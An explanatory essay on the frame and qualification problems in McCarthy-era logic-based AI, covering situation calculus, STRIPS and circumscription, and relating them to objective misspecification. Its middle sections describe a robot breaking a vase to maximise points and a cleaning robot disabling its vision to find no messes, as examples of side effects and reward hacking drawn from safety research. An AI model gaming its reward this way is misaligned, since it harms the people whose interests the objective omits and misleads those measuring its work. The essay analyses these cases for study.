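# The frame and qualification problems of symbolic AI as precursors of objective misspecification

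## What did logic-based AI set out to do?

In logic-based artificial intelligence, people write down what a machine should know as sentences in a formal logic, and the machine decides what to do by drawing conclusions from them. It is part of symbolic AI, an older family of methods that use explicit symbols instead of patterns extracted from data. From 1969 on, researchers ran into two difficulties when they tried to describe ordinary actions. They had to state everything that an action leaves unchanged, which they called the frame problem, and they could not list everything that might stop the action from working, which they called the qualification problem.

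Much later, engineers training machines to earn a high score met a problem that looks similar. The score omits things people care about, and the machine damages them while pursuing a high score. AI researchers call this objective misspecification. The similarity may be deep or only a coincidence of wording, and deciding which requires some vocabulary from both fields.

### A machine that deduces and then acts

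Logic-based AI goes back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), still the most influential figure in its logical branch. At a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958, he presented the advice taker, a program that had not yet been written. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) starts from the difference between instructing computers and instructing people. A programmer gives a computer a sequence of commands, while someone instructing a person mostly describes the circumstances and adds a few words about the result they want. McCarthy hoped to instruct machines the way we instruct people, so that anyone could improve the program's behaviour by telling it more facts, while knowing little about how it worked.

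McCarthy's example is a trip to the airport. The traveller is at a desk at home, and the car is at home too. The program stores facts as sentences such as at(I, desk), at(car, home) and at(airport, county), along with general rules about where one can walk, where one can drive, and where one is after going somewhere. The sentence want(at(I, airport)) sets the goal. The program should deduce that walking to the car and then driving leads to the airport. The last line of the deduction is the command do(go(desk, car, walking)), which the program executes.

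McCarthy preferred general rules because listing individual facts would take too many sentences, and much the same difficulty arises in the frame problem. He could have given the machine a separate sentence for each pair of places one can drive between, but a county with n known places would need n(n − 1)/2 sentences, or 4,950 for a hundred places. People plainly do not memorize such a list, and he thought giving one to the machine would be cheating.

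The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who took part in the discussion, disliked nearly all of McCarthy's proposal. He asked how a machine with millions of facts would pick out the few that mattered. He also doubted that "walk to your car" really followed from the premises, since a taxi might be cheaper, or the traveller might decide to cancel the flight. McCarthy replied that "the logic is intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed", and that the program was meant to conclude only that it should set off for the car, not that the traveller would arrive. That answer is fair, but it also shows a weakness in the plan. A valid proof guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true, so the program depends on people giving it true sentences.

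McCarthy and Patrick Hayes worked the plan out in much more detail in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They divided intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is the representation of the world in a form from which the solutions to problems follow. The heuristic part is the mechanism that uses this information to find a solution and decide what to do. Most AI research up to then had gone into the heuristic part, but their paper dealt only with the epistemological part.

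To keep the two apart, they imagined a pair of programs. The reasoning program searches for a strategy that it can prove will reach the goal, then executes it. The Missouri program, whose motto is "Show me", relies on a human experimenter to supply the steps of the proof, which it checks and acts on if they hold. It therefore needs no skill at finding proofs. If even a patient expert cannot complete the proof, the sentences in the program's memory are inadequate. The frame and qualification problems are both problems about what to write down, so a faster search would not have solved either.

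### One formula and three gaps

The notation in which McCarthy and Hayes wrote such sentences is the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can write that down, so the machine only ever holds some facts about a situation. A fluent is a fact or quantity that can differ between situations, such as whether it is raining in a given place. Formally it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, often just true or false. An action leads from one situation to another, and the term result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that results when person p carries out action a in situation s. Here is their formula for opening a safe, with the key and the safe written out as words where they used abbreviations:

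has(p, key, s) ∧ fits(key, safe) ∧ at(p, safe, s) → open(safe, result(p, opens(safe, key), s))

The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula means that if person p is at the safe in situation s and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p opens it with the key. The conditions to the left of the arrow are preconditions, which must hold for the action to have its intended effect, and the effect is on the right. Planning means chaining such formulas so that the effects of one action supply preconditions for the next, until the goal is among the effects.

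Even a formula this short contains decisions that are easy to miss. The condition fits(key, safe) does not mention the situation s, so it is not a fluent. This means a key that fits a safe will always fit it, and nobody can change the lock. That decision is harmless in an example, but if it were wrong, no inference from these sentences would reveal the mistake.

Now suppose the person wants to take money out of the safe, which requires being at the safe. The formula covers only the state of the safe after it is opened, so we can't infer from it that the person is still there, as anyone would assume, or where the key and the money are. The frame problem is how to represent what actions leave unchanged without writing a separate sentence, called a frame axiom, for nearly every pair of action and fluent.

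The formula's left-hand side is also incomplete. McCarthy and Hayes described its three conditions as sufficient, so the formula is false if glue blocks the keyhole. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the preconditions of a real action in advance.

The ramification problem is how to represent the indirect effects of an action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who walks into a room also brings their shirt into it. Similarly, a burglar who carries off a safe also carries off the money inside.

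From the late 1970s, philosophers also used "frame problem" for the wider question of how a reasoner finds what is relevant to its situation without examining everything it knows. Bar-Hillel had asked more or less the same question in 1958. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* distinguishes the logical problem from the philosophical one, and calling the wider question the relevance problem helps keep them separate.

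### Telling a machine what to achieve

Goals hardly come up in this work. McCarthy and Hayes mention only briefly that the reasoning program has goals "as given by the experimenter". They asked what a machine must be able to represent to prove that a strategy reaches its goal, which is a separate question from whether the experimenter had given it the right goal.

An objective is whatever people build or train a machine to achieve. It can be a goal like want(at(I, airport)), a learned measure of what people prefer, or a reward function. Reward functions come from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most points. The reward function is the rule for awarding the points. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) defines it as a function that gives the machine the value of every combination of state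 and action.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot earns 100 points for getting the box across and loses one point for every second it takes. Going round the vase takes twelve seconds and earns 88 points, while going through it takes eight seconds and earns 92, so a robot that maximises its points goes through the vase.

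The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change that a machine causes but its objective does not mention. Many side effects are harmless, and some are welcome. This one is harmful because the owner liked the vase, so this is a case of objective misspecification, a mismatch between the machine's objective and what its designers or users want.

A competent machine can still fail in this way. In the three-state toy planning problem in *Expectation Alignment* (2024), the machine can bring about the outcome the user wants, but the behaviour that scores best under the specified reward leads to a different one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models omission with a world that has L attributes and a reward function that covers only J of them, where J < L. In the living room, the reward covers the box and the clock but omits the vase.

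Deducting points for breaking the vase would protect the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can identify and penalise every possible disruption. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the economics of contracts, where drafters routinely fail to cover every contingency, and call reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

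An objective can also go wrong without leaving anything out. A cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its vision so that it finds none. Amodei and colleagues call this reward hacking. Here the designer chose the right goal but measured it badly, so the frame problem is much more comparable to the vase example than to this one.

### False descriptions and unwanted objectives

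A robot can break a vase for two reasons that look the same to an observer. Its description of the world may be faulty. If nothing in its memory covers vases toppling when a robot bumps into them, it wrongly predicts that the vase will stay intact. Alternatively, its description may be perfect, so that it correctly predicts the crash but loses no points for it. More data about vases would fix only the first problem. Amodei and colleagues classify accidents by the same distinction. A wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", while in another class of accident the designer got the objective right but the machine acted on poor beliefs.

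An illustration of the same difference comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's work on intention. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what is in the basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the detective corrects his list. A shopper with the wrong things in the basket has to change the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". A machine's description of the world works like the detective's list and can be false. Its objective works like the shopping list, which no fact about the basket can make false. An objective can be wrong only by failing to match what someone wants, as when whoever wrote the shopping list forgot the butter.

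McCarthy's airport example states facts and goals in the same notation. If at(car, home) is false, the traveller finds an empty driveway, and it is clear which premise to remove. If want(at(I, airport)) is inaccurate because the traveller wanted to get to the airport cheaply, the plan still works and every prediction comes true, so only the traveller can tell that anything went wrong. Bar-Hillel raised the option of taking a taxi as an objection to the deduction, but it is arguably a better objection to the goal, which mentions a place and leaves out the price.

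The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a designer who says that a reward function captures what users want is making a claim about the users. That claim can be false, but the robot cannot check it by looking at the room.

In a footnote to their discussion of side effects, Amodei and colleagues wrote that the problem "seems related to the frame problem". They offered this as an intuition, without an argument. The way people build AI systems has also changed since 1969. McCarthy and Hayes did consider breeding programs by simulated natural selection, which might produce intelligence without anyone understanding it. They thought this "a dangerous procedure", because a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand might get out of control. Many of today's systems learn from data, and what they learn typically bears no discernible relation to logic, according to the Stanford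 Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nobody writes frame axioms for such a system, and often nobody writes out its whole objective either. It is therefore an open question whether the difficulty of writing an objective is a form of the older difficulty of writing axioms about action, and whether learning removed either difficulty or only moved it to a part of the system that nobody can read.

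## Why must a machine be told what an action leaves unchanged?

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem while formalising a phone call. Person p wants to talk to person q, and the plan is to look up q's number in the phone book and then dial it. In the starting situation, s0, p has a phone book and a telephone, the book lists q, and q is at home. Two general rules, slightly simplified here, describe what the actions achieve:

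has(p, book, s) ∧ listed(q, book, s) → knows-number(p, q, result(p, lookup(q), s))

knows-number(p, q, s) ∧ has(p, telephone, s) ∧ at(q, home, s) → in-conversation(p, q, result(p, dial(q), s))

The machine should be able to prove that the plan ends in a conversation. Call the situation after the look-up s1. The look-up rule and the facts about s0 show that p knows the number in s1. To use the dialling rule, the machine must also show that p has a telephone and q is at home in s1. But the premises state these two facts only for s0. The machine can't complete the proof because the premises don't rule out that p lost the telephone by opening the book.

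McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by extending the look-up rule. Under the new rule, after p looks up the number, p still has whatever p had before, and q is still wherever q was. The machine can then prove that the conversation will take place, but they called the additions "quite ad hoc". They chose those two fluents because this plan needs them next. If p also needed the light on to see the dial, someone would have to add that the light stays on. The repair doesn't cover dialling, so once the conversation starts, the machine can't prove that p still has the telephone.

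The additions may also be false. Lenhart Schubert, in *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, pointed out that in a world with other people in it, nobody can be sure that q, or all of p's belongings, will stay put while p reads the phone book. (The phone call can fail in many other ways too, which is the qualification problem.)

### Why deduction leaves the value open

A conclusion follows deductively from premises only if it is true in every possible case where the premises are true. The original premises could all be true in a world where opening a phone book makes telephones vanish, but p would never get to talk to q in that world, so the conclusion does not follow. A person ignores this possibility because they already know about books and telephones, but the machine has only the sentences people gave it. If those sentences don't determine what an action does to a fluent, the fluent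 could have any value afterwards.

The labels s0 and s1 keep facts about different situations separate. Without them, a fact would carry over by itself, even after an action had made it false. Suppose the machine stores the unlabelled fact that a chair is in the house, and then someone moves the chair to the garden. Deduction can add the fact that the chair is in the garden, but it never removes anything, so the chair is now recorded in both places. The labels prevent this, but every fluent then has to be established again for every new situation.

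The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with two actions, painting and moving. Each has an effect axiom, which is a statement of what the action changes:

- After Paint(x, c), the colour of x is c.
- After Move(x, p), the position of x is p.

Object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden, so we expect a blue object in the garden. The effect axioms give us the garden but not the blue, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Two frame axioms exclude it, along with the possibility that painting an object changes its position:

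- After Move(x, p), the colour of x is whatever it was before.
- After Paint(x, c), the position of x is whatever it was before.

Here is what the machine can prove about A at each stage:

| Stage | Effect axioms only | Frame axioms added |
|---|---|---|
| Start | red, in the house | red, in the house |
| After painting | blue, position unknown | blue, in the house |
| After moving | colour unknown, in the garden | blue, in the garden |

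The machine needs only the frame axiom about moving to derive the final result. Without the frame axiom about painting, A's position is unknown after painting, but the move then determines it. If someone moved A first and painted it second, the machine would need the frame axiom about painting instead.

### A long list, but a finite one

McCarthy and Hayes calculated that with n actions and m fluents, one might have to write down mn conditions stating what each action leaves unchanged. A household robot with 20 actions and 50 fluents has 1,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes two fluents, 40 pairs need effect axioms and the other 960 need frame axioms.

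Even 960 is probably too low. In *The Frame Problem Today*, a 1987 draft, McCarthy wrote out the painting and moving example for a world with several blocks and needed four frame axioms instead of two. Moving a block leaves the positions of the other blocks unchanged, and painting a block leaves the colours of the others unchanged. So an action that changes a fluent for one object may still need a frame axiom for that fluent for all the other objects.

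A finite set of axioms can state everything an action leaves unchanged, although some accounts of the frame problem claim otherwise. McCarthy's four axioms apply to every block, so they are enough for ten blocks or ten million, and he described them as a full statement of what doesn't change. As long as the vocabulary is fixed, the list ends at about mn axioms, one for each pairing of an action with a property, and a person could write a thousand of them by hand. The claim that no finite list is enough fits the qualification problem much better.

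The list is still a serious nuisance. In his abstract for the same paper, McCarthy concedes that people can write out the frame axioms when there are only a few actions and properties, but he calls this unreasonable and even infeasible for a general database of common sense, where both numbers are large. He also thought that human performance showed the list must be unnecessary, because we aren't conscious of knowing huge numbers of these facts and we don't recite them when we explain what an action does. The first reason is fairly weak, since people may know many things they aren't aware of. The second is better, because McCarthy wanted people to instruct machines the way they instruct each other.

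Keeping the list up to date is also difficult. Suppose the robot's owner wants it to keep track of the temperature in the kitchen. This one new fluent may need 20 new frame axioms, one for each action, and the owner has to know what all 20 actions are. A new action may need 50, one for each fluent it leaves unchanged. Old axioms can also turn out to be false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone moves an object into a pot of paint. If we add an axiom that this changes the object's colour and keep the old axiom that moving an object never does, the machine can derive a contradiction until someone finds and rewrites the old axiom. This undermines much of the appeal of the advice taker, which people were supposed to be able to improve just by telling it more facts.

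Reasoning with the axioms can also take many steps. In his draft, McCarthy considers a robot that needs some fact to be true after 1,000 actions, none of which affects that fact. The obvious proof takes 1,000 steps, each showing that the fact is still true after one more action. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had complained that most steps in such proofs would go into showing that something is still true. McCarthy replied that the proofs don't have to be long. If all 1,000 actions move blocks, and the machine has already proved that moving blocks affects only their locations, it can show in a single step that the colours haven't changed.

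This reply is good but limited. It requires a logic in which one can state facts about whole sets of fluents and whole sequences of actions, and McCarthy admitted that no system of axioms for AI yet contained that much. He also set aside the question of how a program would find the short proof. If there were no pattern in which actions affect which fluents, the machine might have to trace every step. This didn't bother McCarthy, because a person couldn't easily work out the answer in that case either.

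### Listing only the changes

In a program with 50 variables, a line that sets location to "garden" leaves the other 49 unchanged, and the programmer doesn't have to say so. McCarthy and Hayes suggested treating fluents the same way. One would declare a number of fluents as attached to a "frame" and describe each action by listing the fluents it changes, with all the others presumed unchanged. McCarthy later explained that the name comes from coordinate frames in geometry, where one can change one coordinate of a point and leave the others alone. He also thought "persistence problem" might have been a better name.

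McCarthy's draft shows how this works in logic. Let c(v, s) be the value of fluent v in situation s, and let a(v, d, s) be the situation that results from s when v gets the new value d. Two of his general axioms do most of the work:

c(v, a(v, d, s)) = d

w ≠ v → c(w, a(v, d, s)) = c(w, s)

Together they mean that the changed fluent has its new value and every other fluent keeps its old one. Painting then needs only one axiom of its own:

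result(paint(x, k), s) = a(colour(x), k, s)

To show that painting a chair doesn't move it, the machine only has to prove that the chair's position and colour are different fluents. It no longer needs a separate frame axiom for each pair of action and fluent.

The machine must still be able to prove that any two fluents are different. With 50 fluents, a separate axiom for each pair would mean 1,225 axioms, which looks worse than the original list, but the number of axioms needs to grow only in proportion to the number of fluents. McCarthy left showing this as an exercise for the reader. One way is to give each fluent its own number, so that the machine can prove two fluents are different by showing that their numbers differ.

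He still didn't think frames were adequate. Each new fluent has to be attached to a frame, so either the person who tells the machine about the fluent has to know about the frame, or the machine needs a general way of attaching it. The 1969 paper had already described another difficulty. Fluents that change independently in some circumstances depend on each other in others, so changing one may also change fluents that nobody listed.

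### The STRIPS rule

The best-known way of listing only the changes comes from a Stanford Research Institute project on Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Cordell Green, who worked on the project, had built a planner that relied on theorem proving for everything. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) reported in *STRIPS* that the frame problem prevented it from solving nontrivial problems. Their planner, also called STRIPS, keeps a list of formulas that describe the world at one moment, without situation labels. It uses theorem proving only for questions about that moment, such as whether an action's preconditions hold, and works out the result of an action by editing the list.

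Each action comes with a precondition, a delete list and an add list. This is the description of push(k, m, n), which means pushing object k from m to n:

- Precondition: the robot is at m, and k is at m.
- Delete list: the robot is at m; k is at m.
- Add list: the robot is at n; k is at n.

Suppose the robot and box B are at b, box C is at c, and the robot pushes B to a. The program deletes the old positions of the robot and B and adds the new ones. C's position stays on the list because nothing removed it, so the program doesn't have to prove that C stayed put. B doesn't end up in two places, because the program can delete facts, which deduction can't do. With 20 actions, someone has to write 20 of these descriptions instead of about 1,000 frame axioms.

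The "STRIPS assumption", as Fikes and Nilsson (1993) call it in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, is that an action affects only what its add and delete lists mention. They recall being frustrated with the logical difficulties and needing a planner that worked.

The assumption saves a great deal of work, but it makes omissions more dangerous. If someone forgets a frame axiom, the robot can't prove something true, whereas if someone leaves an entry off a delete list, the robot keeps treating something false as true. Suppose the list of facts about the living room includes the fact that the vase is intact, and whoever described pushing a box didn't think about vases. After the robot pushes the box through the vase, that fact is still on the list.

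Fikes and Nilsson dealt with one kind of omission. From the positions of two boxes, the program may infer that they are next to each other and store that fact. If the robot then pushes one box away, the stored fact becomes false, but no delete list includes it. Fikes and Nilsson chose some basic facts, such as positions, and required the delete lists to cover only those. The program stores every other fact together with the basic facts it depends on, and before using it checks that those basic facts are all still in its list of facts. This handles indirect effects that the machine can trace back to basic facts. It doesn't help with the vase, because the fact that the vase is intact wasn't derived from any other fact.

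STRIPS also relied on the assumption that only the robot's own actions, taken one at a time, changed the world. This assumption often failed when Shakey carried out a plan in a real room. Fikes and Nilsson therefore added a monitor that, after each step, checked only the facts the rest of the plan depended on. In the telephone example, p would look up from the book and check that the telephone was still there, without checking the colour of the walls.

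By 1973 there were enough proposals for a survey, and Hayes's *The Frame Problem and Related Problems in Artificial Intelligence* described them in a uniform notation. STRIPS became the basis for most research on automatic planning for many years, although Fikes and Nilsson themselves called its solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed". McCarthy objected that STRIPS could express only facts about a single situation and couldn't compare different situations. A list of what is true now can't record that the cup is where it was this morning. To allow such comparisons, logicians had to state the STRIPS rule inside the logic, as a law of inertia by which a fluent keeps its value unless something is known to change it.

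## Why can the conditions for an action's success never all be listed?

Even a perfect law of inertia would not guarantee that p gets into a conversation. Suppose the machine can prove that p still has the telephone after looking up the number, and that q is still at home. It can then use the dialling rule to prove that dialling leads to a conversation. The proof is valid, but its conclusion may be false because the dialling rule is false. Telephones break down, and people who are at home don't always pick up.

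McCarthy and Hayes pointed this out in 1969, right after their discussion of the frame problem. They named seven ways the plan could fail:

- Someone has torn the page out of the phone book.
- p is blind.
- Someone has inked out q's number on purpose.
- The telephone company printed the wrong number.
- q got a telephone too recently to be in the book.
- The phone system is out of order.
- q suddenly becomes incapacitated.

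The look-up rule already excludes a q who is too new to be in the book, since it requires that the book lists q. But neither rule excludes a misprint, a breakdown or a sudden illness. One could add a condition for each of these, and the dialling rule would then begin like this (the sign ¬ means "not"):

knows-number(p, q, s) ∧ has(p, telephone, s) ∧ at(q, home, s) ∧ ¬broken(phone-system, s) ∧ ¬incapacitated(q, s) ∧ …

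McCarthy and Hayes saw no end to the difficulties that could prevent a phone call, because "we can think of as many additional difficulties as we wish". Their own list leaves out the ordinary case in which q, the person being called, is already on the phone to someone else.

They described the difficulty as "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong", but didn't name it. McCarthy called it the qualification problem in 1977. Some later work, including Ginsberg and Smith's *Reasoning About Action II*, also dates the discovery to 1977, which is eight years too late. In a 1979 draft, *Circumscription and philosophy*, McCarthy recalled that the problem had come up immediately and the name only later.

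### The boat and the potato

McCarthy's 1977 paper, *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, used a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. Cannibals who outnumber the missionaries on either bank will eat them. Anyone who solves the puzzle assumes that people can cross a river by boat, but a boat may leak, and a rowboat needs oars. One could even require, in an example Ginsberg and Smith quote, that no passing hawk drop a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

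Three years later, in *Circumscription*, McCarthy imagined giving the puzzle to a man he calls an inventive dunce, who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When told there is no bridge, the man proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When he hears the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. Once the puzzle is reworded to rule out both faults, he suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

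The man makes two kinds of objection. The bridge is another way across, which the puzzle never excluded. Only the leak, the missing oars and the sea monster concern the preconditions of rowing. McCarthy discussed both kinds together because he hoped one method of reasoning would deal with them.

The best-known example, which Ginsberg and Smith also credit to McCarthy, is starting a car. Turning the key works only if the car has fuel, a connected battery and sound wiring, and if nobody has stuffed a potato into the tailpipe. The potato is memorable but slightly misleading, because it suggests that only freak accidents cause trouble, when flat batteries are common.

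An obstacle's rarity or seriousness doesn't settle whether a rule should mention it. In *A Lot of Concepts*, a later glossary of ideas in logical AI, McCarthy compares two conditions for taking a commercial flight. It is easy to state that a passenger needs a ticket, but the need to wear clothes should stay unstated unless it comes up. An airline would presumably turn away a naked passenger as firmly as one without a ticket. The difference is that people planning a trip often don't have a ticket yet, but they can count on wearing clothes.

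### Leave it out or check it

Suppose a programmer leaves out the potato and writes the rule that turning the key starts the engine if there is fuel and the battery is connected. This rule is false, and the consequences can be worse than an occasional wrong prediction. Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* gives the example of a robot whose rule is that it can move one block onto another whenever both are clear. Suppose the move fails although both blocks are clear, perhaps because one is stuck to the table or the gripper has jammed. This observation contradicts the rule, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot can't record the failure without making everything else it has recorded useless.

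Suppose the programmer adds the potato to the rule. The rule is now more accurate, but the machine can use it only after proving that there is no potato in the tailpipe, so someone has to go and look. If the rule had 200 such conditions and each took ten seconds to check, the driver would spend over half an hour checking them before every trip. Even that wouldn't be enough. Thielscher asks how the driver could know that nothing clogged the tailpipe during the walk back to the driver's seat.

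Some checks are circular as well as slow. The obvious way for p to find out whether the telephone company printed the right number is to dial it, which is the action p wanted to be sure about.

The add and delete lists in STRIPS let a programmer skip whatever an action leaves unchanged, but, as Ginsberg and Smith note, the programmer must still state every qualification explicitly. People get by because they ignore nearly all obstacles until something draws their attention to one. Thielscher considers this rational, at least at first sight, and concludes that the absence of a potato in the tailpipe shouldn't be an ordinary precondition for starting the car. The machine should assume that the tailpipe is clear, and drop the assumption if it learns otherwise or the car won't start.

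### Is the frame problem a special case?

McCarthy suggested in 1977 that the frame problem may be a subcase of the qualification problem, so that a good solution to the qualification problem might solve both. McCarthy and Hayes had already hinted at this in 1969. They proposed stating that dialling "normally" leads to a conversation, and letting the machine conclude that it probably will unless it knows of something that rules this out, such as a broken phone system. They thought the same approach might resolve many of the difficulties with frames, but warned that these ideas were tentative and might prove useless.

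The suggestion is attractive because "dialling leads to a conversation unless something prevents it" has the same form as "the telephone stays in the house unless something moves it". If a machine had a general method for reasoning with "unless", it could use the method on both sentences, and nobody would have to write an axiom saying that opening a phone book doesn't move telephones. McCarthy admitted that he hadn't carried out the reduction. He returned to it in later work, and *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1986) included the frame problem among the applications of his method for assuming that as little as possible is abnormal.

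There is good reason to doubt that the frame problem, in the narrow sense, is a subcase of the qualification problem. It concerns the length of a list that someone could in principle finish, and clever notation can shorten that list without guessing. Thielscher handles the frame problem in ordinary predicate logic and adds default assumptions only afterwards, for the qualification problem.

But individual frame axioms do have unlisted exceptions. Schubert's objection to the telephone example was that q might go out while p reads the phone book. The axiom that q stays at home can therefore fail in unforeseen ways, just as the rule about dialling can. McCarthy's suggestion seems right about whether frame axioms are true in a world with other people in it, but it doesn't explain why there are so many.

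### What "cannot be listed" could mean

McCarthy and Hayes wrote of an "impossibility" but didn't prove it. They gave seven examples and remarked that it is easy to think of more. Euclid, by contrast, proved that no finite list contains all the prime numbers. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add one, the result has a prime factor that isn't on the list. McCarthy's dunce has no such method for producing a new objection to every list, and for all anyone knows he would run out after ten thousand.

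The conditions for an action's success can provably all be listed if the vocabulary is fixed. Suppose a language has 20 fluents, each either true or false, and that together they determine whether an action works. They have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, so the list of combinations in which the action works may be very long, but it is finite and states the action's preconditions completely.

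McCarthy discusses a version of the missionaries puzzle by the AI researcher Saul Amarel, in which three digits give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. There are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, and the conditions for a crossing fit in a sentence or two. Boats can't leak in this version because the three digits have no way to represent a leak.

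The impossibility therefore depends on an open vocabulary. In *A Lot of Concepts*, McCarthy contrasts theories in which a person decides beforehand what to take into account with everyday situations, where there may be no prior limit on which facts are relevant. An astronomer can calculate a comet's path from gravity alone, ignoring the gas escaping from the comet, and make a new theory if the gas turns out to matter. A robot working in a kitchen has no person to make a new theory for it when a fact it left out turns out to matter.

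If physics supplies a fixed vocabulary that covers everything, some enormous formula might specify exactly which arrangements of particles lead to a running engine. But nobody could check whether the formula held, because it would have to cover the hawk overhead as well as the engine. McCarthy and Hayes pointed out that a description of the world as particles may be correct but is no use for expressing what people actually know, such as that John is at home.

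Three claims about the list of conditions are easy to confuse: that it is infinite, that it is finite but nobody knows all of it, and that only a general clause, such as "unless something prevents it", can cover everything on it.

McCarthy wavered on whether the list is infinite. In the 1979 draft he wrote that the conditions for an action seemed to need "an infinite amount of detail", but in *Circumscription* he wrote of "an impractical and implausible number of qualifications". Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, reports that some philosophers think an exact version of a hedged generalisation in science might also have to be infinitely long.

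McCarthy's later wording is easier to defend. One can list endless exceptions by naming different vegetables that might be in the tailpipe, but the single condition that nothing blocks the exhaust rules them all out. Ginsberg and Smith built a method on this observation. They state general constraints on the world, such as "no engine runs with a blocked exhaust", and treat an action as impossible if its result would violate one of them.

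The saving is real, but the constraint about exhausts doesn't determine whether the potato stops the engine or the engine blows out the potato. Ginsberg and Smith remark that a potato in an exhaust nozzle surely wouldn't keep the space shuttle on the ground. Someone therefore has to specify which constraints can block which actions.

Exceptions can also have exceptions, even in a world that contains only a few blocks. In one example, a robot can't move block A to where block B is, because B is in the way. If A and B are joined, however, B moves too and is no longer in the way, unless block C is behind it.

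The examples don't rule out a finite list that nobody has finished, but nobody could tell when such a list was complete. Ginsberg and Smith also point out that a language may be unable to express some obstacles at all. If a robot's language has no word for glue, its programmer can't add glue to the list. Ginsberg and Smith set this difficulty aside and worked only on obstacles that are tedious to write down or slow to check.

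The claim that a general clause is needed has the best support, but only in a limited form. Someone who plans an everyday action in everyday terms has to act before knowing every way it could fail, so they need a clause that covers obstacles nobody has named. This doesn't apply to chess, where the rules determine which moves are possible. It also doesn't show that a complete list is impossible in principle. McCarthy and Hayes made a good practical argument but stated it a little too strongly.

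### "Unless something prevents it"

McCarthy wrote such a clause into logic with a predicate for obstacles. His rule for moving a block, slightly simplified, is:

(for every z, ¬prevents(z, move(x, y), s)) → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s))

The main rule is that if nothing prevents the robot from moving x onto y, then x is on y afterwards. Separate sentences list the known obstacles: x or y isn't a block, something is on top of one of them, or x is too heavy. When someone discovers that glue can also prevent the move, they add a sentence about glue and leave the main rule unchanged. This suits the advice taker much better than a rule that someone has to rewrite whenever they discover a new obstacle.

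The rule is short and may well be true, but the robot can't use it to determine whether anything is preventing the move right now. McCarthy conceded that, taken literally, such a clause seems to mean only that "a tool can be used for its intended purpose unless it can't". He thought it was still useful because it suggests a plan that uses the tool. It is useful in this way to a person, who already has some idea of when tools fail. But a machine that relies on deduction has to prove that there is no obstacle of any kind, which it can't do by checking the known ones. This single condition is even harder to verify than the 200 it replaced. McCarthy's answer was circumscription, a way of conjecturing that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts the machine has taken into account.

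A machine might instead use the probability that an action will fail. McCarthy objected that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before bridges or sea monsters occur to them, so they have no set of possibilities to which they could assign probabilities. This objection is only half convincing, because a driver may know that the car fails to start one morning in a hundred without knowing any of the reasons. But that figure is the same every morning, so by itself it doesn't help a driver who has just seen a child with a potato behind the car.

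Philosophers of science have a similar problem with *ceteris paribus* laws, which hold "other things being equal". An economist might claim that, other things being equal, people buy less of a product when its price goes up. The law is false without the qualification, because people sometimes buy more, but the qualification may make it trivially true by excluding every exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* describes the challenge as a position "between falsity and triviality", and the dispute is largely about whether such laws have any testable content.

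Kowalenko argues in *Ceteris Paribus-Laws* that a hedged generalisation can count as a law if a set of conditions can replace its ceteris paribus clause, and that researchers can derive these conditions from the statistical model they used to interpret their data. He supports this with three studies in human biology. This is a serious objection to the view that no such clause can ever be replaced. But a statistical model contains only the variables that researchers chose to include, so it works for the same reason as Amarel's three digits. A kitchen robot can't count on anyone having chosen the right variables for it.

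Another reply is that the clause has content as long as every exception has its own explanation. The potato meets this condition, because a blocked exhaust explains why the engine won't run. This may be enough for a scientist deciding whether to keep a law after it has failed, but the driver has to decide whether to rely on the rule before anything has failed.

In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws*, Lange discusses the law of definite proportions in chemistry, which states that a compound always contains its elements in the same ratio by mass. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms replace aluminium atoms at random in the crystal, so the amount of chromium per unit of oxygen can differ by a factor of five between samples. Polyoxyethylene is another because its chains vary in length. Lange argues that the law's ceteris-paribus clause still has a definite meaning, because someone who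 understands these two cases can give compelling reasons for grouping the mineral olivine with ruby, and nylon with polyoxyethylene, without a list of all the exceptions.

This is a good answer for chemists, and it probably explains how people manage with "unless something prevents it" in daily life. But a machine without the full list would need to recognise new cases, and it lacks that ability too. If a programmer wrote that the car will start unless there is a potato in the tailpipe "or something like that", the machine would have to work out that a turnip in the tailpipe counts and a potato on the back seat doesn't.

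## How far did default reasoning solve the two problems?

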